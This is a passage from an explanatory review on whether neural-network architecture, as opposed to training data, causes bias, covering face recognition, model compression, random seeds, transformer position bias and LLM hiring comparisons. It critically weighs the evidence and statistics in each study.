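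The search does not isolate the effect of the layers, because it also varied the loss, optimiser and learning rate. The three winning recipes described in the paper all use the CosFace loss. Two have a learning rate of about 0.3, and the third has a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0006. The existing networks were not tuned this way and ran at either the learning rate their makers had published or one of two common values. To show that the new layers caused the improvement, the team would have to train the old block with the new recipe and the new block with the old recipe.

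The winning designs also differed between the datasets. By the paper's numbering, all four contain at least one filter of 1 by 1 pixel with normalisation before it, but the ordinary DPN block has 1 by 1 filters too, and the rest of the block varies a good deal. SMAC_000 has only 1 by 1 filters, while SMAC_680 starts with two of 5 by 5. The tests on race and age do not show that a design stays fair on new data, because the team tested the trained weights on new photographs rather than training the same design on a new dataset.

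A few existing networks, including VoVNet and DenseNet, also gave widely varying results when the team retrained the leading models with three random seeds. For such networks, disparity measured from a single training run may not describe the design well.

The oddest result comes from label flipping. The paper highlights that this remedy gave SMAC_000 a rank disparity of 0.03, the lowest of any model, but it also more than doubled the disparity of SMAC_010 and tripled its error. According to the numbering, the blocks of these two designs differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after the middle filter, though their training settings may differ too. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* found that putting normalisation before or after the activation function can determine whether an untrained network's first guesses are lopsided, so its position is not a trivial choice. But if such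 a small change separates the best result from the worst, the 0.03 looks more like a lucky combination than a property of the architecture.

In an earlier version of the work, *On the Importance of Architectures and Hyperparameters for Fairness in Face Recognition*, Dooley and colleagues claimed only that architectures and hyperparameters are "instrumental in reducing bias". That wording fits the experiments better than "inherent" does. They warn that they studied only a few datasets and that their results may not hold for others.

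### Changing the mix of men and women

Comparing designs can explain why one has a larger gap than another, but not why they all have one. In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the gap comes from the numbers of men and women in the data. Two of them, Samuel Dooley and Micah Goldblum, also worked on the architecture search.

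The researchers trained three networks on CelebA: the small MobileFaceNet, and two convolutional networks from the ResNet family, with 50 and 152 layers. Each training set had 70,000 photographs of 3,967 people, and the share of men ranged from 0% to 100%. The test set was always the same 406 men and 406 women, with equal numbers of photographs of men and women. The next table gives the percentage of test photographs that two of the networks matched correctly after training with the CosFace loss.

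| Men among the people in training | MobileFaceNet: men | MobileFaceNet: women | ResNet-50: men | ResNet-50: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 87.3 |
| 10% | 94.1 | 93.9 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| 50% | 96.1 | 94.0 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| 100% | 96.8 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 80.7 |

The accuracy gap between men and women closed when about 10% of the people in training were men. With equal numbers, both networks were clearly better at recognising men. When the team kept the numbers of men and women equal and varied their shares of the photographs, the gap closed when men supplied about 20% of the photographs. Accuracy on women barely changed as their share fell from all of the training set to half of it, and dropped sharply only when the training set contained no women.

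This is evidence against LeCun's remedy of showing a network each category equally often. The training procedure already gave every person equal weight, and half the people in the balanced set were women, but women's photographs still produced at least one and a half times as many errors as men's.

Whether the choice of network mattered depends on how one measures the gap. With balanced training, the difference in accuracy between men and women ranged from about 2 to 5 percentage points across the three networks and two losses, but the ratio of women's errors to men's stayed between 1.50 and 1.64. MobileFaceNet had a smaller gap in percentage points mainly because it made fewer errors for both groups.

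In this experiment, the mix of people in the training data affected that ratio far more than the choice of network did. For MobileFaceNet with CosFace, the ratio rose from 0.76 when the training data included no men to 3.53 when it included no women. However, the experiment compared only three networks, and Dooley and colleagues found more variety among 29.

### Networks that have learned nothing

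Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. These can still match some faces, because random layers tend to turn similar images into similar lists of numbers. Two photographs of a singer with the same hairstyle and background may therefore produce similar lists, even though the network was never trained on faces.

On a balanced test set, both networks the team tried did better on men than on women across ten random starts. The team had expected such networks to do equally well on both. Accuracy on men when men made up 80% of the test photographs was also higher than accuracy on women when women made up 80%.

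Training data cannot explain this, because the networks were untrained. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the advantage for men remained in the average of ten starts, whereas the lean that Francazi and colleagues found in untrained classifiers averages out over many. The cause must be something that every start shared, which could be the design of the networks or the photographs in the test.

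Cherepanova and colleagues called the result strong evidence for "sources of bias that lie outside what we explore here" and asked for more research. In the later paper, Dooley and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that untrained models are biased "in the same ways and extents as trained models". They take this to mean that the biases are "baked in to the architectures already".

That conclusion goes too far. A balanced test set has equal numbers of men and women, but the photographs of women may still be harder to match. If the men have more varied hair, beards and backgrounds than the women, even a crude comparison will confuse two men less often than two women, whatever the network's design. Comparing raw pixels without a network would be a useful control. If men were still easier to match, the architecture would not be needed to explain the gap. The original paper reports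 which gender the untrained networks favoured, but does not claim that the gap was as large as after training.

People also found the women harder to identify when they answered questions based partly on the same collection of photographs, which is consistent with the photographs being the cause. But the faces that people found difficult were often not the ones that were difficult for networks, so Cherepanova and colleagues suspect that people and networks do worse on women for different reasons.

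### Beards, hair and the test photographs

Research on police mugshots gives better evidence about test photographs. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022), Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues kept two existing face matchers fixed and changed the test photographs. One matcher had been trained on equal numbers of men and women. Both matchers mistook two different women for the same person more often than two different men, and more often failed to match two photographs of the same woman than two of the same man.

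The software the team used detected facial hair in about 90% of the photographs of African American men, 70% of those of white men and almost none of those of women. Beards help a matcher tell different men apart, because a bearded man and a clean-shaven one look less alike than two clean-shaven men. Women's hair often covers more of the face than men's does. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that, in the same collection of mugshots, the face filled 25% to 45% of most photographs of women and 45% to 70% of most photographs of men.

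Bhatta and colleagues removed photographs of bald or bearded people. They then paired each woman's photograph with a man's in which hair covered nearly the same part of the image, and dropped photographs without a good partner. They measured the gap between men's and women's similarity scores with d-prime, the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores. For pairs of different African American people, d-prime fell from 0.51 to 0.13 with one matcher and from 0.41 to 0.09 with the other. For pairs of photographs of the same person, it fell almost to zero. Random samples of the same size did not usually have such small gaps, so the smaller number of photographs does not explain the drop.

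The result was weaker for white people. With the first matcher, the gap for pairs of different people fell by only a quarter. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and King, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that showing equal amounts of face reduced women's disadvantage in matching two photographs of the same person. But it also found that images of two different women tend to be more alike than images of two different men, which suggests another cause.

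The same explanation may not hold for CelebA, because celebrities wear more make-up than people in mugshots and appear in more varied light and poses. But the mugshots show that a balanced test can contain harder photographs of one group, so results from untrained networks don't establish that the architecture is biased.

The design can still be at fault. A passport gate has to recognise all travellers, including women whose hair covers more of the face than a man's usually does. If one network recognises partly covered faces more accurately than another, choosing the less accurate one puts women at a disadvantage that the designer could have avoided.

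### Later tests

Newer studies have tested parts of the claim without repeating the original search. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* by Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) starts from Dooley and colleagues' claim that bias is inherent to architectures. The task was to detect spoofing, such as holding a printed photograph up to the camera. The researchers trained a vision transformer and a ResNet on African and East Asian faces, then tested both on Central Asian faces, which were not in the training data. The ResNet wrongly rejected 10.4% of the genuine faces in the test, and the transformer 2.9%.

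That is a large difference on the same photographs, but the two networks also differed in size and in their pretraining on ordinary images. A smaller transformer without that pretraining rejected only 2.0% of the same group, which suggests that something about transformers may help. But it was unstable. Restarting its training could lower overall accuracy from about 96% to 92%, and in the reported run its error rate was more than three times as high for African faces as for East Asian ones. Ntung and colleagues conclude that fairness "may partly be influenced by architectural design", a much more modest claim than "inherent".

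Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained two versions of one network, with about 50 and 100 layers, using the same settings and the same 1.3 million photographs, balanced across four ethnic groups. The deeper network was fairer on an older measure, the spread in accuracy across groups, which fell from 0.93 to 0.67 percentage points. But that measure allows each group its own match threshold, while a real face recognition gate normally uses one threshold for everybody.

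With a single threshold, the result reversed. Linghu and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which here is 0 if all groups have the same rate of false matches and 1 if all the false matches fall on one group. It was 0.64 for the shallower network and 0.88 for the deeper one. These figures are uncertain because the scores on this test set go up in equal steps of about 0.06, as one would expect if there were only about eleven false matches in total. For example, splitting eleven matches among the groups as 7, 2, 2 and 0 gives 0.64, and 9, 2, 0 and 0 gives 0.88. But the deeper network was also less even across groups on two other test sets, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

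Even then, the effect of depth depended on the loss. With MixFairFace, a loss designed to reduce bias, the deeper network was more even on the first test set, at 0.58 against the shallower one's 0.76. So extra layers don't have a consistent effect on fairness, even within one network family trained on one set of photographs. Because these choices interact, some engineers search over them together. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) describes a program that selects the network and the mix of groups in each training batch at the same time.

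The choice of test photographs can change which group a network seems to favour. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested 266 combinations of model, loss and test set on labelling faces as male or female, which is a different task from recognising people. Changes to the design affected men and women differently. For example, adding shortcuts between layers in a small convolutional network tended to raise accuracy for women and lower it for men.

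But that small network was less accurate for men on a gender-balanced set of Hollywood celebrities and less accurate for women on a gender-balanced set of cricketers, with or without the shortcuts and with every loss the team tried. Someone who tested it on only one of these sets would report a bias against men or against women, depending on which set they used.

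## Model size, compression and random seeds

The face experiments mostly compared different networks. After choosing a network, a team still has to decide how large to make it, how long to train it and whether to shrink it to run on a phone. In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Hooker (2021) argues that these decisions can add to harm even when the data stay the same. Researchers accept that such choices affect accuracy, so Hooker finds it strange that many still think a model only reflects the bias in its data.

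Hooker also gives a practical reason for looking beyond the data. To rebalance a dataset, a team must know in advance which groups are at risk and have labels for their members. Large image and text collections rarely have such labels, and asking people for this information can seem intrusive.

### Why rare cases lose out

When a network is trained to tell whether the people in CelebA's celebrity photographs are blond, blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. The objective is an average over all the photographs, so an improvement on blond women lowers it about 16 times as much as an equal improvement on blond men. Gradient descent therefore tends to learn widely shared patterns first. It learns rare ones later, often using weights that matter for only a few photographs.

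Cutting training short, removing weights or storing them less precisely is likely to hurt the rare cases most, and average accuracy hardly changes because those cases are rare. Early stopping ends training once results on a separate set of examples stop improving, which may be before the network has learned the rare patterns. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and quantisation uses fewer bits for each weight, for example 8 instead of 32.

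Differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, can have a similar effect. A common version caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise, which can easily obscure a pattern that only a few examples support. Hooker cites an experiment in which these techniques reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English.

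Hooker compares training to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. The comparison fits a network with too few weights better than one with more than it needs.

Hooker counts the architecture, loss, optimiser and hyperparameters as model design, so evidence for the essay's claim is not always evidence about architecture. The number of layers and their width belong to the architecture. The length of training, the learning rate and privacy noise belong to training, and quantisation usually changes an already trained model. Pruning is harder to place because it removes connections, which are part of the architecture, but chooses which to remove by the size of their learned weights. The same procedure on other photographs would therefore leave a different network.

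### What compression costs, and to whom

Hooker's essay relies partly on two earlier experiments. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained a network 30 times at each level of pruning, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Storing the weights as 8-bit whole numbers had this effect on only 119 classes. The team's test would flag about 50 classes by chance, which could account for most of the 68 flagged after 30% pruning but not for the 637 flagged after 90% pruning.

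The pictures on which pruning reduced accuracy included some that had no single right answer, as well as rare cases. The team asked 85 people to examine 1,230 pictures, including some that pruned models usually classified differently from unpruned ones. Of the pictures classified differently, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the rest, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%.

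The second experiment, in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The team trained an 18-layer ResNet to recognise blond hair, again 30 times per compression level. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate of false positives, meaning people wrongly labelled blond, rose by 50% for men and only 6% for women. The team concluded that compression consistently amplifies the disparate treatment of under-represented groups.

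Those percentages are relative to very different starting points. The next table converts them into actual error rates.

| Group | Wrongly labelled blond: before | After pruning | Blond people missed: before | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% | 1.4% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Women | 4.1% | 4.4% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Younger people | 2.6% | 2.7% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Older people | 3.2% | 4.3% | 24.5% | 33.1% |

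Women had more false positives than men before and after pruning, and the gap shrank slightly. Blond men are the rare group in the training data, and the network's mistakes about them are false negatives. Pruning raised the false negative rate by about 5 percentage points for blond men and 8 for blond women. The result for men is therefore weaker support for Hooker's mechanism than it first appears. The age results fit the mechanism much better. Older people, a minority in CelebA, had more false positives and false negatives than younger people before pruning, and pruning widened both gaps.

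Other studies report mixed effects of compression on bias. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) reports that rare and complex classes lose more accuracy than others as pruning increases, after controlling for the model, dataset and pruning technique. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) tested networks with 80% to 99.5% of their weights removed. According to a later review of its results, moderate pruning need not increase bias. For language models, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found no clear pattern. One 8-bit compression method raised a model's bias score for age by 9.4 points and lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2 points.

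In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed whole layers, which is more clearly a change of architecture. Their speech-to-text system has a 32-layer encoder that processes the sound, a language model that writes the words and a small component that connects the two. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the connecting component after each cut.

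The researchers measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words per 100 words spoken. Removing two layers lowered the overall rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have thought the smaller system was better. Removing eight layers raised the rate to 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, and widened the gap between them from 13.5 points to 24.5.

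Both groups' error rates had nearly doubled, however, so the ratio between them hardly changed, going from 1.99 to 1.92. The difference in points matters more to somebody who depends on captions, because a transcript with a quarter of the words wrong may still be of use, while one with half wrong is useless. The ratio also depends on which groups are compared. The rate for white speakers rose by only about half, from 20.6% to 31.7%, so Black speakers fell further behind them both in points and in proportion. The rate for Native Hawaiian speakers, the lowest at the start, more than doubled, from 13.4% to 31.4%.

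### Learning the easy part first

Even common patterns can be slow to learn if they are complicated. Neural networks tend to learn the easiest cue first, which researchers call simplicity bias. A network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds may learn to rely on water in the background, which is easier to detect than beak shape and usually gives the right answer. It will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

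In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) show that this tendency can widen a gap even when the groups are equally large and there is no misleading background. They first train a separate network on each group and call the difference in accuracy d̃. Then they train one network on both groups together and call the difference d. The amplification factor is

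k = d / d̃

Suppose the separate networks are right 90% of the time for the easier group and 80% for the harder one, and the shared network is right 89% and 77% of the time. The gap is 10 points with separate networks and 12 with the shared one, so k is 12/10, or 1.2. The harder group does worse in the shared network than its difficulty alone would explain.

Bell and Sagun estimated this factor on 30 tasks they built from small photographs of animals, plants and objects. For an 18-layer ResNet it was 1.19, with a margin of 0.12. For LeNet, a much simpler ConvNet, it was 0.84, so training on both groups together narrowed the gap. LeNet is still not a good choice, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall, which also leaves less room for a gap.

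Within one design, both architecture and training affected the factor. Widening the ResNet reduced it almost to 1. The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled just above 1, so stopping early makes the disparity worse, as expected from Hooker's argument. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, made almost no difference.

They then trained the ResNet to guess people's ages from FairFace photographs, with equal numbers and the same mix of ages for each race label. It was least accurate on Black faces, and in all but one comparison with another group the gap was larger than separate training had predicted. LeCun's remedy of equal numbers would therefore not have been enough. Yet more data reduced the gap most. The team added Black faces until they outnumbered every other group by about 1.6 to 1.

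Some of the difficulty does come from the examples. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded when a network classified a training example correctly and later got it wrong. The examples most prone to this were largely the same across architectures. Bell and Sagun similarly found that pairs of classes that were hard for one model were often hard for another, but the order of difficulty could differ a good deal. They could not predict that order from the distance between the classes' average images.

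### Convolutional networks against transformers

*Biased Attention*, by Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), makes the most direct claim that one family of architectures is more biased than another. They took four convolutional networks and four vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them to recognise CEOs, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers in pictures from Google searches. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. In the other, 90% of the CEOs and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. They trained each network five times on each set, producing 80 models.

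Mandal and colleagues tested every model on the same gender-balanced pictures and measured how much the skewed training set changed its accuracy. The average change was 11 percentage points for the convolutional networks and 17 for the transformers. The researchers suggest that transformers are more affected because they combine information from the whole image, and so can use more clues to a person's gender.

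That is a plausible explanation, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The two families' results overlapped, since one convolutional network changed by 18 points and one transformer by only 13. The team also trained them differently, adjusting only the last two blocks of each convolutional network but every layer of each transformer, which gave the transformers more opportunity to learn the skew. Judging from the published percentages, even with balanced data the transformers were right only about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 55% to 75% for the convolutional networks and 25% for random guessing among the four occupations.

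When Mandal and colleagues blacked out the faces, however, the convolutional networks with balanced training associated occupations with gender more strongly than the transformers did. They say they are not sure why. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models and found no significant difference between families of architectures, which is another reason for doubt.

### Bigger networks and other seeds

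If a shortage of weights were the main problem, larger networks should be fairer. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this on seven image datasets, using ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. The next table shows the gap between groups on four of the datasets. The gap is in percentage points of accuracy for the first two datasets and of AUC, a related performance measure, for the skin images.

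| Dataset and groups | 18 layers | 34 layers | 50 layers | 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, men and women | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Facet, men and women | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| HAM10000, younger and older patients | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, lighter and darker skin | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

There is no trend with model size on the two skin datasets. The differences between sizes are mostly no larger than the spread between repeated runs of one network, which had standard deviations of about 0.6 to 3 points.

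Tan and colleagues also compared how much the results varied with network size, optimiser and batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). They made 35 comparisons, using one measure of overall performance and four of fairness on each of seven datasets. The optimiser caused the most variation in 23 comparisons and network size in four. On CelebA, for instance, the gap between men and women was 6.8 points with one common optimiser and 7.9 with another, while repeated runs varied by about 0.3.

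That is a real effect of training, but not all 23 results are as clear. On HAM10000, the average gap ranged from 3.4 to 5.3 points across four optimisers, but the standard deviation between runs with the same optimiser was 1 to 3 points, so chance could easily produce that ranking of optimisers.

Size clearly mattered on one dataset, Waterbirds, which consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. On a scale where 100 means equal error rates on both backgrounds, the 18-layer network scored 67 and the two largest scored 81. However, the groups in this dataset are backgrounds, not people. The benchmark's size comparison also covers only one family of networks, so it provides little evidence about architecture in general.

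In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy study how repeated training runs differ. They trained an existing speech model further on 460 hours of recorded English and changed one feature of its design, how strongly it condenses the sound before passing it to the language model, while keeping the number of weights the same. At the standard setting, they also trained it six times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training examples.

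The six runs had overall word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on recordings like those used in training, but differed by 8.57 points on a collection of recordings by volunteers. On Fair-Speech, a test set with speakers' ethnicity labelled, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points. A developer who chose among the runs by the first test would not have known which had the lowest error rate for Black speakers.

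The team measured disparity by the normalised gap:

(highest group error rate − lowest group error rate) / overall error rate

In a grid of three design settings and three seeds, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap between ethnic groups, and the design for 8.3%. But the design accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gaps by age and gender. The design also usually mattered more than the seed with 960 hours of more varied training data. In tests of several methods for reducing bias in other kinds of model, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that differences between seeds were small compared with differences between methods on every dataset except one, whose test set had only 400 rows.

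Kolluri and colleagues also tested their shortened encoders on Fair-Speech, but trained each version only once. Their finding that Black speakers lost 0.9 points after the first cut may only reflect the choice of seed, given the 4.68-point spread between seeds, although that spread might be smaller in their system. The later rise to 51.0% is far too large to dismiss as seed variation. Yet the normalised gap was 0.64 before they removed any layers and 0.65 after they removed eight, a quarter of the encoder's layers, so by that measure the disparity barely changed.

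### What it takes to credit the architecture

A researcher who finds a larger gap with one architecture than another must first rule out luck. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gap between runs of the same design. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the runs follow the usual bell curve, two identical designs will differ by more than

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

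about one time in twenty. For the ethnicity gap in Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, σ was 0.108, so two single runs had to differ by more than 0.30 before the difference meant much. Averaging five runs of each design would lower that threshold to about 0.13. For gaps between accents on one measure, they estimated that reliably detecting a moderate difference would take 94 runs of each design, which nobody will do. These thresholds are rough, because they come from only six seeds, and researchers need to estimate σ again for each new system and dataset.

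Reported intervals often account only for chance in the choice of test recordings, and they can be much too narrow. For Black speakers, the interval was 1.76 points wide, while results from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. A larger test set narrows the interval but does not reduce the differences between training runs.

Each design also needs its own tuning, with equal effort spent on each. Dooley and colleagues found that different networks did best with different losses and optimisers, so a shared training setup can favour the network it suits. But separately tuned designs differ in their training as well as their layers, so a careful study would report both comparisons. The shared setup shows what changes when only the network changes, and separate tuning shows whether training the worse network better could have avoided the gap.

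Researchers should choose their measure of disparity before they see the results. Pruning raised men's false positives by half and women's by a sixteenth, yet the difference between the two narrowed slightly. Removing layers from the speech encoder widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers in points but not as a ratio. In both cases, researchers who chose the measure afterwards could report either that compression worsened the disparity or that it didn't.

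Finally, the difference should appear when the team trains the same designs again on other datasets, not only when it tests the same trained weights on new photographs. Tan and colleagues trained new networks on each of seven datasets and found no consistent effect of depth. Nobody has yet done this for a wide range of architectures, with enough runs of each to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

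## Position bias and tokenisers in transformers

Researchers can work out some effects of a design by hand before training starts, without expensive repeated training runs. One such effect is position bias, a tendency to give some places in a text more influence than others. It arises in the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

### Three tokens and a causal mask

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates each list by mixing in others. It computes a score s(i, j) for how relevant token j is to token i, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

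a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The new list for token i is the average of the lists for tokens 1 to i, using these weights. (The layer also multiplies the lists by learned weights, which doesn't matter here.) The average stops at i because the causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy that token from the input.

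In an untrained network the scores are close to zero, as Chowdhury (2026) points out in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, so the attention weights are nearly equal. In a text of three tokens with exactly equal weights, the first token can use only its own list, the second averages the first two lists and the third averages all three. The model uses the last token's list to predict what comes next, and the table below shows how much of that list comes from each position.

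| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| 2 | 11/18 (61%) | 5/18 (28%) | 2/18 (11%) |
| 3 | 85/108 (79%) | 19/108 (18%) | 4/108 (4%) |

In the second layer, the last token again averages three lists, but these are now mixtures. The first list comes entirely from the first token, the second is half from it, and the third is one third from it. The first token's share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 11/18. The three terms in the sum correspond to three routes from the first token to the last. Its information can stay in place for one layer and then move to the last token, pass through the second token, or move to the last token immediately and stay there. The second token has two routes and the third has one.

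Without the mask, every share would stay at 1/3 however many layers there were. This bias towards the beginning comes from the architecture, because the calculation uses no training text, objective or optimiser and gives the same result for any words in any language.

### What pulls the other way

Training changes the scores, so the weights don't stay equal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the tilt toward early tokens persists after training in a simplified transformer that has only attention layers. As long as the learned weights stay within fixed bounds, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Attention weights are computed with an exponential, which is never zero, so every later token takes at least a little from the first token, which takes nothing from the others. Limiting each token to a window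 of recent ones slows this but doesn't stop it.

Designers also have to add information about word order, which they do with positional encodings. Without this information, attention with no mask would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same collection of words. One kind of encoding, the decay mask, subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their score. With m = 0.8, the value Wu and colleagues used, each extra step back cuts a token's weight by more than half, other things being equal. Another kind, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the numbers used to compute the scores by an angle that depends on position. In the theory, it also favours nearby tokens, but much more weakly.

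Within one layer these encodings pull towards recent tokens, while stacking layers pulls towards early ones. With a decay mask, the most influential token lies about

t / (eᵐ − 1)

positions back, where t is the number of layers after the first. For m = 0.8, that is about 0.8 of a position further back for each added layer. A designer who adds layers to make a model more capable therefore also shifts its attention towards the beginning, without choosing to.

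Contrary to the theory, large language models do not take all their information from the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this with residual connections. In a real transformer, a layer adds the result of attention to a token's existing list of numbers instead of replacing the list, so the last token keeps some of its own information.

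In the three-token example, suppose each layer keeps half of the old list and takes the other half from equal attention. After two layers, the last token draws 32% from the first position, 24% from the second and 44% from the third. After three layers, the shares are 45%, 25% and 30%. The middle token has the least influence, so a graph of influence by position is U-shaped. With many more layers of this kind, the first token's share would still approach 100%. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows without bound, later tokens keep a share only if the weight on attention shrinks quickly enough from layer to layer.

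They tested their theory on ten trained models with between 3 billion and 176 billion weights. To measure a token's influence, they calculated how strongly a tiny change in the numbers representing it would change the model's prediction. They then calculated how far, on average, influence would have to move along the text to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. Over 30 combinations of model and text collection, that distance was 0.62 of the text's length for the theory without residual connections and 0.09 for theirs. In a text of 256 tokens, those are errors of about 158 and 23 positions. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part of six models, their theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

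This is good evidence that the mask, the encodings and the residual connections shape influence in real models. But the team measured the balance between attention and residual connections in the trained models, so the result isn't a prediction from the architecture alone.

Chowdhury avoids that difficulty by testing untrained networks. A 24-layer Qwen2 network had a U-shaped profile over 2,048 tokens before any training, and the shape was almost identical with and without rotary encoding. Untrained GPT-2 networks had the same shape. The untrained face networks' advantage for men might have come from the test photographs, but a formula predicts the U shape from the design of these networks.

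### What training data add

Balanced training data do not remove position bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to read eight items, each followed by a label, and then give the label of the one that matched a ninth item. The right answer was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. To test for bias, the team put identical items in two positions and attached the correct label first to one, then to the other. Accuracy should have stayed the same, but deeper networks did increasingly better when the answer came early, whichever positional encoding they used.

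Skewed training data could strengthen or redirect the position bias. When the answer in training was always in the first or last position, two-layer networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle, while a network with only the causal mask learned to favour the beginning but not the end. So the design also affected which skews in the data the network could learn.

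These small networks became less accurate in the middle only when they were trained on data skewed towards both ends. This need not conflict with Chowdhury's finding that the U shape exists before training, because Chowdhury measured influence, while Wu and colleagues measured correct answers. A trained network can find a fact in the middle of a text even if a typical token there has little influence. Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk and colleagues say they have not shown how differences in influence lead to differences in accuracy.

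Ordinary training does not seem to even out the influence of different positions either. In Qwen2, the most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training and about 1,000 times after it. The trained model had learned to respond to boundaries between documents, but the overall U shape remained. This comparison covers one small model, and Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed at the middle of a text could remove the dip there.

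Changing parts of the design other than the causal mask may also help. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, reduce a token's direct weight when its information has probably already arrived through the tokens in between. This adds no learned parameters, and they report better results at finding information in a text.

### Which job candidate comes first

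Position bias can disadvantage a group only when a text places people in different positions. Employers now use language models to compare job applicants, for example, and the prompt has to list the applicants in some order.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The experiment covered 70 professions with ten job descriptions each and repeated every comparison with the names swapped, making 30,800 requests in total. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 chose that candidate more often than the second by a statistically significant margin. They also chose women 56.9% of the time. The gap between first and second place was 27 percentage points, about twice the gap between women and men.

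Those were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. In one part, the models ranked four applicants whose files differed in quality, and the researchers balanced race, quality and position against one another. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. This effect was small, but at least comparable to the largest demographic effect in the rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

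The most recent of these experiments found an advantage for candidates listed later. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs by adding qualifications to a basic version or removing them, so they knew which candidate in a pair was stronger. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that candidate was listed second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger candidate was listed first, these two models chose them less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, although the models could also declare a tie. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

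The causal mask alone would not easily explain why some models favour the first candidate and others the last. The theory also doesn't clearly predict which candidate would win, because a hiring prompt usually opens with instructions, so the first token is not part of anyone's CV, and because an influential CV can count against a weak candidate. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. This would be expected if the first option had more influence, but it doesn't prove that the mask is responsible, and Rozado leaves the cause open.

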